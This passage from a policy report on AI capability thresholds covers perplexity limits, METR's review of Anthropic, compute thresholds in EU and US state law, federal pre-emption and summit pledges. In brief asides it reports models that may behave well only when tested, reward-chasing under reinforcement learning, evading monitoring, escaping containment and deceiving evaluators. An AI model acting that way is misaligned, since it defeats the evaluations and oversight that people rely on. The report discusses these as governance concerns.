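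Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It could compare this directly with OpenAI's scores because OpenAI let it use the same test text and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Few others could do this, since the text comes from OpenAI's internal code. A public body could solve the problem by keeping its own secret test text and running each developer's model on it. Checking perplexity would then be much quicker than testing for dangerous capabilities, but the body would still need access to the models after pretraining.

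For now, the measure suits a forum of developers. Altman suggested discussing it under the White House Accord, a set of safety promises that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", so companies would report their own scores and decide for themselves whether to respect the limit.

### Kaplan's reply

Four days after the Altman and Brockman proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan reports Anthropic's loss figures and agrees that developers should work on shared measures, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His priority is to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

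His main evidence compares the scores that OpenAI published with Anthropic's estimates of the same models' capabilities after all their training.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not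 an upper bound".

Kaplan also expects a limit to change how developers behave. They could train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that scores on Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, improved with the size of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, limiting pretraining could push developers towards less well-behaved models. Kaplan warns, however, that larger models are also better at recognising tests, so they may behave well only because they are being tested.

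Kaplan proposes three measures instead of a single number: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and the amount by which AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Developers would also wait for a period before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

His evidence is strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses later training and wanted to combine it with other measurements. The two seem to agree on the purpose of a limit, and disagree mainly about which measure should count most. If loss is a lower bound, a very low loss is a good reason to stop and examine a model, but a high loss does not justify skipping the examination. A forum could use loss this way without treating it as a complete measure of capability.

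Kaplan's preferred capability score has a comparison problem of its own. It comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical method from educational testing to combine many tests into one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests. In its usual form, a model's expected result on one test is:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

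C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply results rise with capability. The estimate of C therefore depends on which tests go into the calculation. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders would find o3's score of 149 as hard to check as OpenAI's perplexity figures, which is why Kaplan's proposal depends so heavily on auditors.

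### METR's access to Anthropic

The nonprofit METR had already tried to judge one of Kaplan's measures from inside his company, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up research there. They interviewed employees and saw internal figures on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

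METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This result depended partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but he considers that argument untenable once the internal models are included. A government that monitored only released products might have decided that no threshold on acceleration had been crossed.

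METR saw evidence that the public did not, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

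McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the company deciding which evidence about its own threshold outsiders may see.

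Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Cotra and Anthropic reached the same conclusion for different reasons, but if they had disagreed, the policy would have left the decision to Anthropic.

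Developers have since agreed to more regular access. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Such arrangements could support an agreement among companies, or a law in a country whose government trusts the assessors. They would be much less useful in a treaty between the United States and China, because neither government is likely to accept a redacted report from the other's evaluators on a question this important.

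The nuclear powers also had to take measurements without exposing secrets. Their 1990 protocol allowed equipment that limited what the measuring cables could reveal about a weapon's design, so foreign scientists could learn the size of an explosion without learning how to build the bomb. AI evaluators have no equivalent for measuring the acceleration of research, because evidence that research has sped up often also reveals the method. A perplexity score comes closer, since it gives some indication of how good a model is but reveals very little about how to build it.

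## Thresholds in national and regional law

So far, only national, regional and state lawmakers have made AI thresholds legally binding on developers. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute in their thresholds, despite its faults as a measure. One advantage is that a company can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, and so knows early whether the law will apply.

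### The thresholds compared

| Law | Level | Main duties above the level | Who can change the level, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The European Commission, by a delegated act that the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block |
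| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Report safety incidents and publish a report on each new model; with the higher revenue, also publish a safety framework and follow it | The state legislature, by passing a new law |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | The state legislature, by passing a new law |
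| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations | Manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users, report to the government | The government, by amending a decree |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The other three already apply. The South Korean threshold comes from the science ministry's notice of the decree, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises. The EU amended its Act in July 2026 to simplify compliance, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the compute threshold.

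The EU's threshold is the strictest of the four because its duties begin at a tenth of the compute and are more demanding for the developer. Under the provision reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. California's law has no equivalent provision.

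This difference already affects Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations. California does not count those as frontier models, so Anthropic does not have to publish the report that the state requires for each new frontier model. The EU presumes that any of them trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

The penalties differ even more. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. South Korea's is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

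### Where the numbers came from

The 10²⁶ threshold entered American policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023. A company planning to train a model above that level had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it would protect the model, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

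California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. An early version instead covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The cost test would have protected smaller companies once cheaper computing let many of them afford 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and let the state sue them over serious harm. A state agency could have adjusted the compute threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

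A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the shutdown requirement. It mostly requires companies to publish information and report incidents. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

New York's bill went through a similar change. As passed in June 2025, it applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New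 York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, though the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its text with California's and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test, which leaves fewer companies with the full duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A start-up that had raised billions and trained a frontier model would not have the full duties if it had few customers.

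In both states, lobbying weakened the duties and narrowed the coverage but did not change the compute level. The reverse happened in Europe. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in November 2023, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The compromise that December placed the heavier duties only on models above a compute threshold. An earlier draft, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a*, had already set the level at 10²⁵, which at the time probably covered only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's largest Gemini model.

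Once the Act had fixed the duties, the compute threshold was the easiest part to change, because the Commission can amend it without reopening the law. In January 2025, France asked for the threshold to be updated before the rules took effect that August, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for a threshold of 10²⁶ by the same date. It also proposed capability tests as an optional alternative to compute. If developers could choose between the two, each could pick the one less likely to cover its model.

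*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, like companies, supported revising the threshold, while France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. The Commission preferred to keep the question out of its wider simplification of digital rules, which helps explain why the July 2026 amendments did not address it. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

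The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but lets the Commission judge when that is. More models cross a fixed threshold each year, so delay favours those who want wide coverage. Governments that want a looser rule can block a change but cannot make one themselves, so they need the Commission to act.

South Korea's parliament avoided arguing over the compute threshold by leaving its level to a decree. The science ministry issued a draft in September 2025 and scheduled public sessions and consultations for that month, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. The ministry stressed that the draft prioritised promoting AI and aimed to limit the burden on companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, criticised compute thresholds as a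 blunt tool, but South Korea kept its threshold. The American trade group CCIA (2025) objected to the draft's transparency duties and to its process for classifying "high-impact" systems, a separate category based on how people use AI.

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, so South Korea was at most the first single country to impose such duties.

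### How the laws return the decision to companies

A compute threshold determines only which models a law covers. Both the EU and the American states have largely let developers decide which capabilities are too dangerous.

In the EU, a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how developers above the threshold can meet their duties. Independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders in industry, civil society and academia, according to a Commission document republished by Open Future (2025). The Code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a developer has to define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain what safeguards each tier requires.

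Under the EU GPAI Code of Practice, each company chooses where its risk tiers begin. One developer could set its critical tier for biology at the point where a model gives a novice useful advice, and another at the point where a novice could complete an attack with the model's help. Even if their models were identical, the second developer could wait longer before adding safeguards. The Code also lets companies decide who on their staff is responsible for the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must divide oversight, ownership, support and assurance among its staff and describe that division in its safety framework.

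Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to challenge companies' decisions. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists its powers to demand information, test a model, order safeguards, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. But the same page describes private discussions with companies as the Commission's "first tool of choice". If a company's tier for cyberattacks seems too high, the two sides will probably settle the matter there, and outsiders may never learn what they agreed.

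The Commission began using its formal powers within a month. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about model security and independent evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about every case of a model breaking out of containment. The scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June, contributed some of the questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

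Checking what companies declare is harder. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Without such checks, a company could avoid the threshold by understating its compute.

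Companies do not have to sign the Code, but those that refuse must still show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The original Act let the Commission make a code generally valid throughout the EU, but the July 2026 amendments removed that power and left the Commission to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

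California's SB 53 gives companies similar freedom with less supervision. A developer above the revenue cutoff must publish the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. It can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a precise commitment carries more legal risk than a vague one. A company that rewrites its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York also requires companies to explain their approach to such thresholds, according to Davis Polk.

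### The contest between Washington and the states

Congress has not set a threshold of its own, but some of its members have repeatedly tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican lawmakers tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

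President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement declaring that federal rules displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's reply that the FTC has no authority to do this. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has had to rely on lawsuits, money and persuasion.

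That pressure has had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The original law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and had no compute threshold, but similar lawsuits could work against laws that do. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a bill requiring safety protocols and incident reports after the White House opposed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce it.

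Other states ignored the pressure. Hochul signed New York's law eight days after Trump's order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, which it cites as a reason for a single national rule. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue based on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

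#### The developers' positions

Anthropic has been the most favourable to state thresholds. In 2024 it concluded that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed the drawbacks, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium, though the company would prefer a strong federal standard.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to pre-empt state laws, and lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon supported the moratorium. OpenAI softened its position after New York passed its law, welcoming the law but still calling for national rules. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI later sued Colorado.

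The companies and their leaders have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who contributed personally. The group said it would campaign against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation.

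The November 2026 midterm elections weakened the industry's position. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took full control of six more state governments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters concerned about electricity bills and data centres do not necessarily support a particular threshold, but their concerns make it harder for Congress to remove state rules without replacing them.

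#### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in the House combines a federal threshold with limited pre-emption. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting.

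On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would replace this with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could set stricter rules. The effect on existing thresholds depends on which version Congress passes, if it passes either.

| Outcome | California's and New York's thresholds | Stricter state thresholds in future | Federal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
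| Congress passes nothing and the states win in court | Remain | Possible | None |
| Courts accept the administration's arguments | Could lose some or all of their force | Doubtful | None |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Probably remain, if courts do not treat their duties as "new" | Barred in the three areas | 10²⁶ |
| FRONTIER Act with a federal floor | Remain where they protect the public more | Possible | 10²⁶ |

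The worst case for supporters of thresholds is that the administration wins in court before Congress acts, because the state limits could then disappear with nothing to replace them. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the level would stay at 10²⁶ nationwide, but a state that wanted to follow Anthropic's recommendation and lower it to 10²⁵ would have to wait. Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

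A federal floor avoids that delay but creates another dispute. Suppose a state required a short notification from developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, while federal law required an independent audit above 10²⁶. The state law would apply at a lower threshold but impose a much lighter duty, so it would be unclear which law protects people more. Companies would have a reason to take that question to court. They also have little reason to support a floor if it leaves them with as many different state laws as before. Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, says his aim is a harmonised national approach, not pre-emption for its own sake.

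Neither version will pass quickly. The current bill expires with this Congress in January, and Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate. Trump could also veto whatever they pass.

### China's trigger

China regulates generative AI when a company offers it to the public. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that public availability is the main test under the country's binding rules, whatever the model's size. A company may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Afterwards it must control content, protect users and label the AI's output. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service.

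This trigger is easy to check, because anyone can see that a chatbot is available, and it does not become outdated as training methods improve. It also covers small models far below any compute threshold. But it comes late for the risks that worry frontier developers most, since a model could escape its developer's control while still in testing. A company that used a powerful model only for its own research might never reach the trigger. The EU, by contrast, requires notification while a covered model is still in development, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

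Zhao points out another gap, concerning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Publishing the parameters may not count as offering a service to the public, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The gap is substantial because many of the country's leading developers release their models this way.

Chinese officials recognise the newer risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national standards committee TC260, identifies the risk of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators or breaking out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. However, the framework is guidance, so its advice on self-improvement is not currently enforceable, and it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to examine a model in training. The government could use it as the basis for a binding threshold.

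### Whether one jurisdiction's threshold spreads

A large market's rules can affect how companies behave in other countries. If making a separate product for each country costs too much, a company may follow the strictest rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, and a common example is Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU requirement. If AI worked the same way, the EU could set the capability threshold for everyone without a treaty.

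There is good reason to expect the EU's requirements to have some effect elsewhere, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries. It cannot protect the model from theft only in Europe, and once it has tested the model for the Commission, it can use the results in other jurisdictions. In August 2025 OpenAI, which had already done the work for the EU, urged Governor Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as complying with California's rules too.

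But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Several developers had published safety frameworks before the EU's rules applied, so the rules cannot explain all of what those companies now do in other countries. OpenAI's request was also a way to avoid additional duties, not a sign that it wanted stricter ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that Amodei proposed outside evaluators for developers without mentioning that Europe had already put much of his proposal into law.

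The EU's number has not spread. California, New York, South Korea and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all chose 10²⁶, the figure from a revoked American order. Lawmakers seem to have copied a familiar number, and copying does not require market power. Companies' wish for uniform rules did influence the legislature in New York, where it brought a stricter bill closer to California's looser law. Market access can therefore spread weak standards as well as strong ones.

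Companies can also respond to a strict rule by leaving the market or moving the regulated activity to another country. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe this as a game in which a government regulates, companies comply, evade or withdraw, and the government decides whether to extend its law to activities abroad. They define evasion as moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still serving customers in the original one. For example, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and then offered the service in Europe.

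Such regulatory arbitrage is easy with digital products, but Lancieri and colleagues think it is still fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to close the gap. The AI thresholds are hard to avoid by relocating. The EU's rules apply to models sold in the EU wherever the company trained them, and New York's cover models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A developer that moved its data centres elsewhere would still have to comply unless it also gave up its customers in those places.

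Developers can still keep their products out of the EU. In a summary of their research, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Neither case is much evidence about the compute threshold, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it postponed its AI features in 2024, and Meta's main dispute was about using Europeans' data for training. Both companies brought their AI assistants to the EU in spring 2025, which suggests that the market was worth the effort. Meta has nevertheless not licensed some of its image-reading Llama models to companies based in the EU. When a developer withholds a model this way, European users lose the product, but the developer can still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

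Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmented AI regulation with occasional cooperation, rather than a Brussels effect or full harmonisation, because governments consider AI too important to accept another country's rules. The spread of the 10²⁶ threshold is a partial exception, though it is easier to agree on a number than on what rules should apply above it. The EU is not relying on its market alone to influence other countries' rules. After the American midterms, it renewed its push for a global AI agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

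## Summit pledges and company-set thresholds

The EU and the American states let developers decide which capabilities are too dangerous. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments announced a plan to decide this together. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Companies at the summit promised to set their own thresholds, and many did, but the governments have not agreed on a shared one.

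### Two promises in Seoul

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". The dangerous capabilities they named were helping non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

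The British government oversold the agreement in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said countries had agreed to "develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had signed a plan to collaborate, with the "ambition" of developing proposals for consideration, and they did not assign anyone to write them. Chinese officials joined the discussions, but China did not sign.

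The companies had made a firmer promise a day earlier, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the main American developers, Mistral of France, Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies would take advice from their home governments "as appropriate". Under the wording reproduced in METR's *Common elements*, a company may continue if it judges the remaining risk to be below its own threshold.

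More companies had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR had counted 12 companies with published policies by the end of 2025.

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would decide at what level of risk they would not release a model, and governments would decide at what level risks become severe. A government threshold would have given outsiders a standard to compare company thresholds with. For example, if governments had agreed that a model poses a severe risk once it can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen, a company whose own threshold began at a finished weapon would have had to explain the gap. Without a shared threshold, outsiders can compare a company's policy only with its competitors' policies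 and its own earlier versions.

### Paris and New Delhi

At the next two summits, more governments signed and the promise disappeared.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the main text | Main AI powers that did not | Thresholds in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | A plan to identify them before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain | None |
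| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and the EU | None | None |

In Paris, governments adopted the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but neither presented the threshold proposals nor set a new date for them. The United States and Britain declined to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security, the Law Gazette reported. The American government gave no reason, but Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain's explanation fits its record as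 host of the first summit, though refusing also avoided a public split with Washington.

Supporters of stricter rules also criticized the summit. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign such a vague text, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention thresholds or frontier models. In the passage on security, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and take note of a shared online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, all optional to use. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration.

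*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies also made new promises in New Delhi, agreeing to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages. Both measures are useful, but neither would require a company to stop developing or deploying a system. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" and then left them out of the outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped that the commitments would lead to binding agreements.

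Nolan also reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Because both supported the New Delhi text, its coverage was nearly complete. But the index used in the voting model multiplies coverage by strictness, so the text scores zero because its strictness was zero.

### Why the governments' task lapsed

The summits have no permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the agenda, invites the guests and drafts the text, then hands over to a country with different interests. France wanted to attract investment and show that Europe could compete in AI, while India wanted wider access to the technology for developing countries. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan et al., 2026) traces the resulting change in discussion, from existential risks at the Bletchley summit to AI's practical impact at the New Delhi summit. Both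 hosts raised legitimate subjects, but a host with other priorities could drop the thresholds by leaving them out of the draft.

The leaders who had made the promise also lost power. Rishi Sunak, who co-chaired the Seoul summit, lost an election six weeks later. South Korea's parliament impeached his co-chair, President Yoon Suk Yeol, that December. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit and had little interest in President Biden's commitments on AI safety.

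At Seoul, the ministers also resolved to support an international scientific report on AI safety, which had a chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a secretariat inside Britain's AI safety institute. The report survived the same elections and changes of host, and its second full edition appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit. This suggests that the thresholds stalled in large part because nobody was responsible for them. The comparison is imperfect, since a scientific report does not require governments or companies to do anything, and the Trump administration would probably have opposed a shared threshold even if officials had drafted one. Still, a draft would have given the other governments a text to publish or return to later.

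### What Switzerland plans for 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the programme, and public consultations will precede the meeting.

The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, wants a joint declaration that the United Arab Emirates would develop further when it hosts the 2028 summit, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). This could provide some of the missing continuity. Rösti also wants to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). But he would leave most AI rules to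 companies, and his budget of six million francs is small compared with those of earlier summits.

Members of all six groups in the lower house of the Swiss parliament submitted a motion asking the government to put global risks at the centre of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva and work towards results that others can verify, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. One of them, Gerhard Andrey, writes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that Geneva could become for AI what Basel is for large banks, the place where countries negotiate rules for the greatest risks. He says the government hesitated at first but now supports the motion. Its support makes it more likely that delegates will discuss extreme risks. They still seem unlikely to agree on a capability threshold, because Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers instead of heads of government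 and nobody has announced that they are drafting one.

The Seoul pledges did reappear in November 2026, at a separate meeting that President Macron organised in Paris. The signatories of the declaration published by Government.nl cited the pledges as groundwork and promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The companies agreed to maintain ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. That goes further than anything in New Delhi, but a shutdown mechanism is of limited use without a rule on when to use it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, which had signed in Seoul, were not among the original signatories in Paris. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott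 Bessent, joined the meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*.

### The institutes' network and the G7's questionnaire

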